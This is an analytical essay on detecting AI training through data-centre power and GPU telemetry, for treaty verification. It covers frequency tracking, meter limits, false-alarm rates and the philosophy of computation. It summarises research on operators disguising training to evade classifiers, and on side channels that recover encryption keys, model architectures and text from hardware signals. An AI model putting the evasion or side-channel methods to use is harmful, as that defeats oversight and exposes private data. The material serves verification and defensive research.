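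Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model of it. The model has a steady load, strong random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 cycles per second, and short, randomly timed pulses for prefill. They deliberately made the fluctuations strong by treating the whole service as a single server, although fluctuations across many servers would partly cancel. At the frequencies of interest, the simulated inference fluctuates more than training does, but the fluctuations are spread over many frequencies instead of forming a sharp peak. Kimpson and colleagues did not check this model against measured traces.

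The simplest way to look for a cadence is to calculate the trace's spectrum and compare its highest peak with the typical level. One test that Kimpson and colleagues tried sorts the fluctuations into frequency bins about 0.02 Hz wide. If the cadence stays at 0.90 Hz, most of its strength falls into one bin. If it varies evenly between 0.8 and 1.0 Hz, the same strength spreads over ten bins, and the peak falls to about a tenth of its height.

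At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this test detected 98% of training runs when the cadence did not drift. It detected 59% when the drift had a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz, and only 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second test, which looks for a fixed frequency, never detected more than 3% because it works only if the rhythm stays regular for the whole five minutes. The 10% random variation between steps is enough to make it fail.

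### How the Viterbi tracker follows a moving line

A drifting cadence appears as a wandering line on a chart of frequency against time. Engineers who track submarines by the hum of their engines and physicists who search for faint, continuous gravitational waves have to trace similar lines. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from these fields based on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path through a sequence of noisy observations.

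The tracker divides a trace of 300 seconds into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates a spectrum for every frame. Between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each spectrum has 23 bins, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart. The tracker then calculates how far each bin stands out from the others in its frame:

*L*(*j*, *k*) = ln(strength of bin *k* in frame *j* / median strength in frame *j*)

A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, and one 20 times as strong has a contrast of about 3. Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in the building's power from looking like a cadence.

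A path picks one bin *k*ⱼ in each frame *j*. Its score is the average contrast along the path minus a penalty for changing frequency:

*V* = (1/36) × [Σ *L*(*j*, *k*ⱼ) − λ Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1, so a path loses one point for each bin it moves between frames. The tracker outputs the score of the best path.

Suppose a training run has a contrast of 3 in its own bin and 0 everywhere else. Halfway through the trace, the run slows down and its line moves by two bins. A path that follows the line collects 36 × 3 = 108 points and loses 2 for the move, so it scores 106/36, or 2.9. A path that stays in the original bin collects only 54 points and scores 1.5. In pure noise, the strongest bin jumps at random, typically by seven or eight bins per frame, so a path that followed it would lose seven or eight points each time and gain fewer than two.

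There are 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹, but the algorithm doesn't have to try them all. For each bin in a frame, it stores only the score of the best path that ends there, which it calculates from the previous frame's 23 scores. The whole trace takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

The tracker raises an alarm if the best score exceeds a threshold, about 0.91 in these simulations. Kimpson and colleagues chose this threshold so that 1% of traces without a main training run would exceed it. Those traces still contained small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. At this threshold, the tracker detected every training run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. In a run with one step per second, slowdowns of tens of percent correspond to a drift of a few tenths of a hertz. Realistic drifts are therefore in the range where the tracker detected every run and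 the fixed-frequency tests did badly.

These percentages come from 200 traces of each kind, so at the 1% false-alarm rate, two traces without a main training run exceeded the threshold. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% rate would produce about three false alarms daily.

For longer observations, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from all the windows. They first calculated the share *p* of 5,000 simulated windows without a main training run that scored at least as high as the observed one (counting the observed window itself, so that *p* is never zero). They then converted it to

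*e* = 1/(2√*p*)

and multiplied the values of *e* from successive windows, raising an alarm once the product exceeded 1,000. An unremarkable window with *p* = 0.5 has an *e* of 0.71 and lowers the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has an *e* of about 35, so two of them in a row, or ten minutes of observation, are enough for an alarm. If no main training run is present and the windows are independent, *e* averages about 1, and the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most about one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, there were three false alarms. A real facility could do worse, because a job that causes one false alarm may run for weeks and cause many more. When operators tried to hide a training run, this test still caught at least 87% of runs within a day, and the most effective disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same result in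 a small-scale experiment.

### What kind of meter is fast enough

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each of them over no more than half a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that performance collapses soon beyond these limits:

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | nearly all |
| 2 | none | nearly all |
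| 1 | none | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Averaging does so much damage because a one-second average of a one-second cycle is always the same, wherever the average starts. In general, averaging over τ seconds reduces a swing at frequency *f* to a fraction

|sin(π*f*τ)/(π*f*τ)|

of its true size. With half-second averages, 64% of a swing at 1 Hz remains, but only 30% of one at 1.5 Hz.

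A sensor can report readings often and still average each one over a long time. The power sensor that *LLM-PowerTrace* used for inference reported about ten values a second, but each was a smoothed average, apparently over about a second, so the sensor would meet the first requirement but not the second. Many grid instruments are fast enough. The type that Dominion used, for example, reports 30 or 60 readings a second.

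Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing. At that rate, a meter records a cycle faster than 1 Hz at a false, lower frequency, so 1.4 Hz appears as 0.6 Hz. The tracker finds the false frequency just as well. A meter that filters out fast cycles before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

Without the filter, however, unrelated fast oscillations can also appear in that range. Cheerla describes a 14.7 to 14.8 Hz oscillation that a data centre's backup power supplies produced for about two hours. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would record 14.7 Hz as 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the training range. At twenty readings a second, it would appear at 5.3 Hz, outside the tracker's range. A verifier therefore has good reason to choose a meter that samples well above the minimum rate.

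The equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that removed 90–100% of the swing around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%. Operators may also weaken the signal by smoothing their power draw to help the grid. The rack batteries in *EasyRider* (2026), for example, spread sudden changes over thirty seconds or more. A second meter between the batteries and the chips would recover the signal.

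The tracker also misses runs with a cadence below 0.3 Hz, unless the verifier uses longer frames to search lower frequencies, and it isn't designed for training in which the chips rarely communicate. The absence of an alarm is therefore weaker evidence than the 96% figure suggests. Kimpson and colleagues could not replace the simulation with a laboratory test of a single chip, because one chip has no others to wait for. On an A100 drawing 370 watts, the cadence changed the power by only a few watts. Measuring the depth of the swing at a real facility requires an external meter on a real cluster, and Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study.

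### Regular work that is not training

Some inference is as regular as training. If an operator uses one group of servers only for prefill and keeps them fully busy, or runs a large batch of test questions through a model, the chips may repeat the same forward pass and data transfer. *LLM-PowerTrace* measured a related cycle on servers that always had the same number of requests in progress. The requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then the next group began, so the power rose and fell once per group. At 50 tokens a second per request, a 512-token answer takes about ten seconds, which makes the cycle too slow for the tracker's range. A 50-token answer takes one second, which is in the middle of that range.

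Even if each server's power draw cycles regularly, the building's total may not. If the servers start their groups at different times, their swings mostly cancel, and the combined swing grows only as √*N*, where *N* is the number of servers. A batch job that keeps thousands of chips in step is therefore much more likely to cause a false alarm than a chatbot service with the same number of chips.

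Simulations that advance in regular time steps, such as the climate model ICON, could also cause false alarms if their steps fall within the tracker's range.

A chip's power-management circuit can also cause regular fluctuations in power. Kimpson and colleagues found one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in a single A100. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under a constant load. These frequencies fall within both the tracker's range and Ko and Zhu's range for fine-tuning. The effect should matter less in a large facility, because the circuits on different chips probably run independently. With 10,000 chips, their combined swing would then grow by a factor of 100, while that of a synchronous training run would grow by a factor of 10,000. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this on a cluster. Dominion's swing at 0.40 Hz falls in the same range, so no one could have told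 from its frequency alone whether it came from the workload or from the chips' power-management circuits.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested whether more elaborate detectors could tell such loads from training. One detector added up seven measures of a trace, including the Viterbi score. A logistic regression combined those seven with an eighth, and a random forest used features of the trace's shape instead. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they also labelled as training at least 97% of the traces from each of five simulated loads that improved no model. These included periodic inference, a non-AI program with a regular cycle, and a power controller. The researchers had built all five to have a regular cycle, so the result doesn't show how common such loads are in real data centres.

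A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, and treat an alarm at one of those frequencies with caution. The verifier would need access to the facility's hardware to draw up the list.

The meter detects many chips working and pausing together, at a rate that changes only slowly. Training a large model is a common cause of this pattern, but not the only one. Even when the cause is training, the operator may have permission for it, since several proposed agreements allow fine-tuning and small training runs. The pattern doesn't reveal how large a run is, and the energy reading gives only a loose bound on the number of operations.

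## Outcome, purpose and content

A verifier who correctly identifies a trace as training knows the workload class but not the two higher levels of computational meaning, which are the outcome (what difference the computation made) and the purpose (what someone wants the result for). Content is the numbers that the chip handles, such as the text of a prompt, the weights of a model or a secret key. It isn't a level of meaning, but anyone who could read it could often work out the outcome and make a good guess at the purpose.

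### Training without a trained model

In one November 2026 test, Kimpson recorded the power trace of a GPU that computed every update to a model and then discarded it, which left the model unchanged. Kimpson's signature check, which compares a trace with recordings of declared work, flagged every five-second window of this run, just as it did when the GPU kept the updates.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check flags anything unlike the declared work, including non-AI programs. The classifiers are a better test. Both versions Kimpson trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings labelled 100% of the undisguised training as training, including the discarded updates.

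It would be surprising if they had done otherwise. In its simplest form, an optimizer update replaces each weight *w* by

*w* − η*g*

where *g* is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a number that the developer chooses. If η is zero, no weight changes. If η is far too large, the update ruins the model. In all of these cases the chip moves the same amount of data and does the same arithmetic, so the dip in power that gives training away doesn't depend on whether the new weights are any good.

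Training also fails for ordinary reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes running each stage of post-training (the fine-tuning after the main training) several times with different learning rates and other settings. The final stage, which used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, took about five days, and at least one of those was lost to instability. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that failed attempts took up a larger share of its main reinforcement-learning stage, 775 of 2,472 GPU-hours, or almost a third.

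Even a healthy run does some work from which the model learns nothing. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a common method in which the model answers each question several times. If an answer receives the score *r*, its weight in the update is

(*r* − μ)/(σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that question, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one answer in four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The right answer then has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the right answer more likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing, although the GPUs have generated four full answers.

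A long trace gives some indirect hints about the outcome. A run that crashes stops early, and developers rarely pay for weeks of training that isn't working. The *Olmo 3* developers continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, answers grew longer as training went on, which would lengthen each step and so change the slow cycle in power draw. But longer answers are not always better, and a developer may continue a bad run by mistake. A verifier would have to test the model before and after training to find out whether it improved.

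Many rules don't depend on the outcome. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose limits the number of operations in a training run, and a failed run uses as many as a successful one. The outcome matters more if a verifier wants to know what the operator now has.

### Reinforcement learning and the edge of the class

Reinforcement learning blurs workload classes, even though they seem easier to define than outcomes. Each step generates answers with the model, scores them, and updates the model with forward and backward passes. The GPUs that generated the answers then receive the new weights and start again. According to Gholipour and colleagues, generation often uses the same software that companies use to serve models to customers.

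Generation can take up most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025), which draws on its developers' experience of training large models, gives some of the highest figures:

| Run | Share of training time spent on generation |
|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, larger model, first stage | 23% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, smaller model, first stage | 37% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, shorter answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% |
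| *CantoneseLLM v2*, smaller model, second stage | 81% |
| *History Rhymes*, code, limit of 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, larger model, second stage | 87% |
| *History Rhymes*, mathematics, limit of 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes*, limit of 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

Answer length explains much of the spread. In the simplest arrangement, the update has to wait for the longest answer. In the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time. *History Rhymes* describes one step in which the first GPU to finish its answers sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

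Generation is a much smaller share of the operations. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) estimates the operations in a step as

2*ND*₁ + 6*ND*₂

where *N* is the number of weights, *D*₁ the number of tokens the model generates and *D*₂ the number it trains on. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for 2/(2 + 6), or 25%, of the operations. If it trains on only a quarter of them, the share rises to 57%. Suppose generation takes 80% of the time but only 25% of the operations, and the update accounts for the rest of both. The chips then perform operations about 12 times as fast during the update as during generation. A legal threshold in operations and a verifier's tally of GPU-hours would describe the same run very differently.

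In large reinforcement learning runs, separate GPUs often generate the answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run of roughly four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, with 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU. So 80–84% of the GPUs generated answers, and about 1,600 to 2,100 updated the model. The main training before that took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about 135,000 GPU-days. Reinforcement learning took about 294,000 GPU-days, more than 230,000 of them for generation.

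Most of the Beam GPUs were doing inference during this stage if "training" means the operations a chip performs, including a backward pass and an optimizer update, but all of them were training if it means all the work that goes into improving a model. Under the second definition, the same chip running the same forward passes is doing either training or inference, depending on what happens to its output after it leaves the chip. That distinction is partly a matter of purpose, so a power trace of one generating GPU can't be expected to show which of the two it is doing.

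*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) has a more lopsided example. It trains a small model to suggest ideas to a large one, which then tries to solve problems with them. In a typical step of 413 seconds, the large model's attempts took about 300 seconds, judging them took 85, and updating the small model took about 10. Most of the computing in this training run is therefore inference with the large model, which the run doesn't train.

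Generating answers for training differs from serving customers in some ways that could affect power. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the whole batch of questions is available at the start of each training step, whereas customers' requests arrive at unpredictable times. Power might therefore start high, fall as the answers finish, and stay low while new weights arrive. At 462 seconds per step, the median for the smaller model in *CantoneseLLM v2*, this cycle would repeat about 0.002 times a second, far too slowly for a tracker that looks for a cycle near once a second. Some developers also let the phases overlap, which would blur the cycle. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson recorded reinforcement learning, so it's unknown how well their classifiers would handle it.

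A rule that restricts training but permits inference has to define training. Counting only the chips that perform updates would leave out most of the GPU time in a run like Beam's, but counting generation as well would require the verifier to know where the output goes.

### One program and two datasets

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes the same language model twice, once on recipes and once on instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Both runs use the same chip, program and settings, and each dataset has 100,000 passages of exactly 512 tokens. Every matrix has the same dimensions and number format in both runs, and in a dense model the kernels run in the same order. Both runs belong to the same workload class, and both may succeed.

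The numbers in the matrices still differ, and their values affect power. But the factor of 1.88 that Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured came from extreme inputs such as matrices full of zeros. Power would probably differ far less between two collections of English text, and nobody has found a power pattern associated with pathogens.

A mixture-of-experts model offers a better chance, because it sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, or experts. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) compared which experts one such model, Mixtral 8x7B, selected on general web text and on mathematics problems. In the three layers examined, the model selected certain pairs of experts more often than others, particularly on the mathematics problems. If the experts were on different GPUs, mathematics might therefore keep some GPUs busier than web text would. A verifier who metered each GPU and had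 recordings of both kinds of text might tell them apart, but those recordings wouldn't show whether an unfamiliar third kind was dangerous.

Even if the power traces are indistinguishable, the machine stores the recipes and the pathogen instructions as different patterns of charge in memory. Someone who copied the memory and knew how the program stores text could read both datasets, and a biologist could then judge which was dangerous.

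Suppose a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme both train a model on the pathogen data. They use the same program, the same type of chip and the same starting weights, and they process the passages in the same order. Apart from small hardware variations, the two machines go through the same states, and they can end up with identical models. Even a complete record of every transistor could not distinguish the two purposes, because they differ only in what people plan to do with the models.

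If the information a verifier needs is in the machine but missing from the power trace, a faster meter, a second kind of sensor or a memory inspection might help. If it isn't in the machine at all, the verifier needs evidence about people and organizations, such as who paid for the run, who receives the model and what they use it for.

### A gate that computes two functions

Philosophers have a much smaller example of a physical system that doesn't settle what it computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electrical gate with two inputs and one output. A low voltage is between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, and a high one is between 1.0 and 1.5:

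| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

A logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if "high" means true. If "low" means true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the same gate computes OR. Changing the interpretation doesn't change the voltages or currents, so the power trace stays the same, however good the meter is.

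The ambiguity is common but not universal. A NOT gate still computes NOT when the labels "true" and "false" are swapped. Of the 16 possible functions of two true-or-false inputs, four stay the same under this swap. With five inputs, only one function in 65,536 does. Fresco and colleagues use this result to argue against the suggestion that indeterminacy affects only small, uninteresting systems.

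Fresco and colleagues also give the example of a box that adds voltages: inputs of 1 and 2 volts give an output of 3 volts. If the voltages stand for ordinary numbers, the box computes 1 + 2 = 3. If they stand for logarithms to base 10, it computes 10 × 100 = 1,000. They argue that saying the box really just adds confuses a physical accumulation of voltage with the addition of numbers, and that anything that settles whether the inputs are logarithms lies outside the box.

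*The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) defines computational indeterminacy as a case where a system might be computing several functions and there is "no fact of the matter" about which. Not everyone agrees that there is no such fact. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines a gate connected to pressure sensors on the left and right of a robot's gripping surface. The gate's output is high whenever at least one input is high. If high voltages represent pressure, OR explains how the arm moves, but if low voltages represent pressure, AND explains it. On this semantic account, what the voltages represent determines what the gate computes.

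Other replies do not appeal to representation. Dewhurst defines the computation by the physical voltages themselves. Fresco and colleagues object that two AND gates with different voltage ranges would then compute different functions, which seems wrong. Some philosophers appeal to the components next to the gate, but Shagrir notes that the ambiguity can extend to the whole system, so others appeal to the system's environment. Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, argues that a system computes one definite function relative to a labelling scheme, which depends on the context. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the view that the system's physical structure alone fixes the computation.

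A verifier doesn't have to choose between these views. If labels, representations or surroundings determine whether a gate computes AND or OR, a meter on the gate can't register the difference, because it lies outside the gate. If only the gate's own structure counts, whether it computes AND or OR isn't a further physical fact that the meter could have missed.

A more radical argument would undermine workload classes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) illustrates it with a rock that passes through four temperatures as it warms in the morning sun. If we label these 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock appears to compute NOT repeatedly. Putnam and Searle used arguments of this kind to conclude that every physical system, or at least every sufficiently complex one, computes practically anything. If they were right, asking whether a chip was training a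 model would be pointless.

The usual reply is that the rock only happens to match the sequence. A real NOT gate would also have responded correctly to a different input, while the rock's temperature would just have followed the sun. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, a review of a recent book, describes a stricter test which requires, among other things, that the physical states carry as much information as the computational states they stand for. This test is meant to rule out arbitrary labels like the rock's, but it seems to leave the AND/OR ambiguity, since swapping two labels loses no information.

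I find the modest version of indeterminacy convincing, but not the radical one. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns AND into OR, but it doesn't turn a forward pass into a training step. A chip that performs updates has a repeating causal pattern that a chip doing only forward passes lacks, and this pattern is there under any consistent labelling. So the philosophical argument gives no reason to doubt that power traces can reveal the workload class.

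The claim that power traces do not reveal meaning holds when "meaning" refers to what the numbers stand for. The equation for heat spreading along a rod has the same form, after a change of variables, as a standard equation for pricing stock options. The same program, run on the same numbers, can therefore solve either problem, and only the people who supply the numbers know which.

### Keys, architectures and text

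Attackers have been recovering secrets from power traces for decades, which is a serious counterexample to the claim that power doesn't reveal content. Engineers call such a signal a side channel, meaning a physical by-product of computing that carries information about the computation.

In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun recovered encryption keys from the power draw of smart cards. The attacker had to hold the card, know which encryption method it used and record many encryptions with the same key. The keys had 56 bits, which gives about 72 quadrillion possibilities, far too many to compare with a trace one by one. The method instead worked on six bits of the key at a time, with only 64 possibilities for each piece. A chip's power draw can therefore depend on its data strongly enough to expose a secret, even though a casual observer sees only noise.

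Neural networks leak information too. Two of the attacks that Gargiulo and Kulp cite recovered a network's architecture, meaning the sequence and sizes of its layers but not the values of its weights. Maia and colleagues did this in 2022 using the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. They needed only one query, whose dimensions they knew but whose contents they didn't, and a classifier they had trained on the signals of standard kinds of layer. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues recovered architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, with a method they describe as long-range. So an attacker doesn't always have to touch the machine, although the signal still comes from particular hardware and not from a whole building's electricity supply.

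A model's architecture is much more informative than its workload class. It might help a verifier tell whether an operator was running the model it had declared. But it does not reveal the training data, and two models with the same architecture can have very different abilities.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed text from the expert selections of gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers. In each layer, the model selects 4 of 32 experts for every token. Given only these selections, a decoder they trained identified 91.2% of the tokens in unseen 32-token passages of web text. A simpler decoder that processed one token at a time identified 63.1%.

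The expert selections can carry more than enough information to identify each token. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so one layer's selection can carry at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits, and 24 layers at most 363. The model uses some combinations more often than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp's estimates for the separate layers add up to 206 bits. The true total is lower still because some of the information overlaps between layers. Picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits.

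The 91.2% figure comes from a decoder that Nuriyev and Kulp gave the correct expert selections for all 24 layers. They didn't measure any physical signal, so it is not a success rate for reading text from power. They consider power and electromagnetic emissions a plausible source of such selections, and cite earlier work by Ding and colleagues that inferred the active experts from a GPU's internal performance counters. Errors in the selections made the decoder less accurate but not useless.

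The decoder also benefited from training on 100 million tokens of text paired with the expert selections they produced in the same model it was tested on. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test it on another model or establish how its accuracy changes for passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens. They still recommend that companies protect expert selections as carefully as the text itself, which seems right to me given how little effort the simpler decoder took.

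### Known programs and short lists

In all of these cases the observer already knows a great deal. The attacker knows the encryption method and needs only the key, or knows the standard kinds of layer and needs only their order and sizes. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder uses a known model and has to recover only the text. The observer then uses the signal to choose from a limited set of candidates, often one piece at a time, such as six bits of a key, one layer or one token. In most cases the observer can also practise on examples with known answers.

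How close the meter is to the hardware matters just as much. At 6.7 bits per reading, the limit for Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulated facility, a meter that takes 20 readings a second collects at most 134 bits a second. A single GPU that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second can process about 25,000 input tokens a second with a model of 8 billion weights. Even at only one bit of new information per token, that is nearly 190 times what the meter can collect, and the meter covers thousands of GPUs. However, a slow meter on one server that generates a single answer at 50 tokens a second would have enough capacity in theory, if the signal were there at all.

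A verifier of an AI treaty is usually in a worse position than these attackers, because the operator chooses the program and can change it, the set of possible programs is open-ended, and many chips contribute to the same reading. Even if a verifier could overcome these obstacles, operators would have good reason to refuse a probe that can read their training data or their customers' prompts, because it could also be used for espionage. A much slower probe than Gargiulo and Kulp's would reveal less and identify the workload class nearly as well.

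A verifier who recovered the content would still not necessarily know its purpose. A prompt about a toxin might come from a doctor, a novelist or a poisoner. Combined with knowledge from outside the machine, content narrows the range of plausible purposes, sometimes to one.

The claim that power traces do not reveal computational meaning is a fair rule of thumb for an outsider with a meter and no other information, but it is false as a law of physics. An observer can sometimes use a power trace to pick out one computation from a list of candidates, if the candidates load the hardware differently, the observer knows how, and the meter is close and fast enough to register the difference. The observer has to get the list from another source, and the trace cannot show which of two purposes someone had for running the same program on the same data.

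## Memory traffic and other readings from inside the chip

Besides power, a GPU's own sensors and counters record how busy its memory is and how much of it is in use. These memory readings can distinguish kinds of work that draw similar power.

The weights of a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights fill 16 GB. To decode for a single request, an H200 has to read all 16 GB for every token. At 4,252 GB per second, the practical maximum that Kukreja and colleagues measured, it can do this about 266 times a second, with the memory busy the whole time. To prefill a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the chip performs about 66 trillion operations, which takes 0.16 seconds at 400 trillion operations a second, but it needs to read the weights only once. Reading them over that time averages about 100 GB per second, a little over 2% of the maximum, and intermediate results add some traffic. Heavy memory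 traffic with little arithmetic therefore points to memory-bound work such as decode, while high power with little memory traffic points to compute-bound work.

But compute-bound work isn't always training. Rahman and Tajdari placed 286 configurations of non-training work on a roofline chart for an H100, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within training's range of arithmetic intensity. They chose the configurations as difficult cases, so the share would probably differ in a real data centre. Prefill in 32-bit format matched training almost exactly, and image classification entered the range with larger batches. Decode stayed memory-bound. Memory traffic can help a verifier recognize decode, but it can't reliably separate prefill from training.

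The standard reading is also coarse. Nvidia's "memory utilization" is the share of time the chip spent reading or writing its main memory, not the number of bytes it moved. The optimizer update causes a burst of traffic, but it is so short that one reading a second can easily miss it.

### Memory in use

Training takes up more memory than inference because the chip has to store a gradient for every weight and the records that the optimizer keeps. Adam, for example, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. A common arrangement uses 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers for the update:

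| What the chip stores | Bytes per weight in training | Bytes per weight in inference |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | – |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | – |
| Average of the gradient | 4 | – |
| Average of the squared gradient | 4 | – |
| Total | 16 | 2 |

Llama 2 7B has 6.7 billion weights, which require 107 GB of memory in training and 13.4 GB in inference. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass.

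The eightfold gap often disappears in practice. An inference server stores intermediate results for every request. In Llama 2 7B, these take 2.1 GB for a request of 4,096 tokens, so about 45 simultaneous requests of that length would bring total memory use to 107 GB. Some serving software also reserves most of the free memory when it starts, so the reading is high even before the first request arrives.

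Training can also need much less than 16 bytes per weight on any one chip. Developers of large models usually divide the weights, gradients and averages among many GPUs. With eight GPUs, each stores 16/8 = 2 bytes per weight, as much as a GPU that holds a full copy of the model for inference. In low-rank adaptation, only the small set of added weights needs gradients and averages. If the added weights amount to 1% of the model, the total is 2 + 0.01 × 16 = 2.16 bytes per weight.

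Changes in memory use over time may be more informative than the total. Training software often sets aside space for Adam's averages only when it performs the first update, so memory use climbs and then levels off. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses how much memory use changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off. These features help only if the verifier's recording includes the start of the job.

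### Weights that change

Only training changes a model's weights, so a reading that showed whether the weights were changing would identify training much more directly than power or memory use.

A check of the weights would also distinguish Kimpson's run, which discarded its updates, from one that kept them, but it wouldn't show whether a change had made a model better or worse.

In reinforcement learning, such a check could show a verifier that the model is changing, even on GPUs that only generate answers and whose power traces show only forward passes. These GPUs receive new weights after each step, perhaps every few minutes, whereas a GPU that serves customers may keep the same weights for weeks.

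None of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study shows whether weights change. To detect a change, a monitor would need the weights' location in memory, because inference constantly writes intermediate results elsewhere in the same memory. It would also have to distinguish an update from loading a different model.

Scher and Thiergart rated this idea's feasibility "Medium" and estimated a development time of under three years, but they were unsure how to build it or how reliable it would be. "Medium" means that it requires some new technology, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it in a year. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, which assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks.

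Scher and Thiergart rated numeric precision "Low", although they put its development time at under a year. Number formats don't reliably separate training from inference. They cited a large language model trained with 8-bit numbers, and the 2026 training runs that used 8-bit and even 4-bit formats seem to justify their doubts. Precision could still help separate AI from conventional simulations that use 64-bit numbers.

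### Nine readings once a second

Rahman and Tajdari's June 2026 study is the largest test so far of whether ordinary telemetry can identify training. Collecting its nine readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the GPU and doesn't require access to code, weights or training data.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory to the B200 with 192 GB. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised) and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 included Fourier transforms, *n*-body simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs.

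From each 30-second window, they calculated 166 features, such as the average of a reading, how much it varied, and how closely it resembled its values a few seconds earlier. They then used a random forest to classify whether each window came from training. Like Gargiulo and Kulp, they split the recordings into five groups and tested on each in turn, but they split by run instead of by model.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows, even though each contained only about five values of each reading.

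The classifier gets only one reading a second, so it can't follow a cycle that repeats every second or resolve the dip during an optimizer update. It presumably relies on slower patterns, such as memory filling up, changes in average load, and cycles that last many seconds.

A program could appear in several runs, so the classifier may have been tested on programs that were also in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari also ran a harder test, using only undisguised work, in which they left one whole workload out of training at a time. Accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6%.

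The classifier transferred well to new hardware. When it was trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work was 100% for eight of the nine held-out models and at least 99.4% for the other, the B200. The training data probably included much of the same work run on the other GPUs, so this tests transfer to new hardware more than to new programs. Variety in the training examples mattered a great deal, since classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often fell below 50% accuracy on data-centre GPUs.

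Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on 20 families of disguised training, each missing from the classifier's examples. Detection averaged 92.2%, but ranged from only 43% to 87% for families designed with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier. The researchers expect disguise to be too costly for leading models, though they didn't measure the cost of the hardest cases.

The collection leaves out some of the workloads a verifier would see most often. No run used more than eight GPUs, and none involved a server answering many users at once. In Kimpson's work on prefill, a classifier that scored high on one collection failed on another, which suggests that these gaps could matter more than the difference between 97% and 98% accuracy.

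### Alarms when training is rare

As with the supply-current classifier, most of the telemetry classifier's alarms can be false when training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 windows come from training, it flags 99 of those and about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct.

| Share of windows that are training | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
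| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of the classifier's alarms were right, but most of the runs in their collection were training runs. A site that has promised to do only inference belongs near the bottom of the table, unless the operator is breaking that promise on a large scale. Each of its GPUs would produce 2,880 windows a day and about 88 false alarms.

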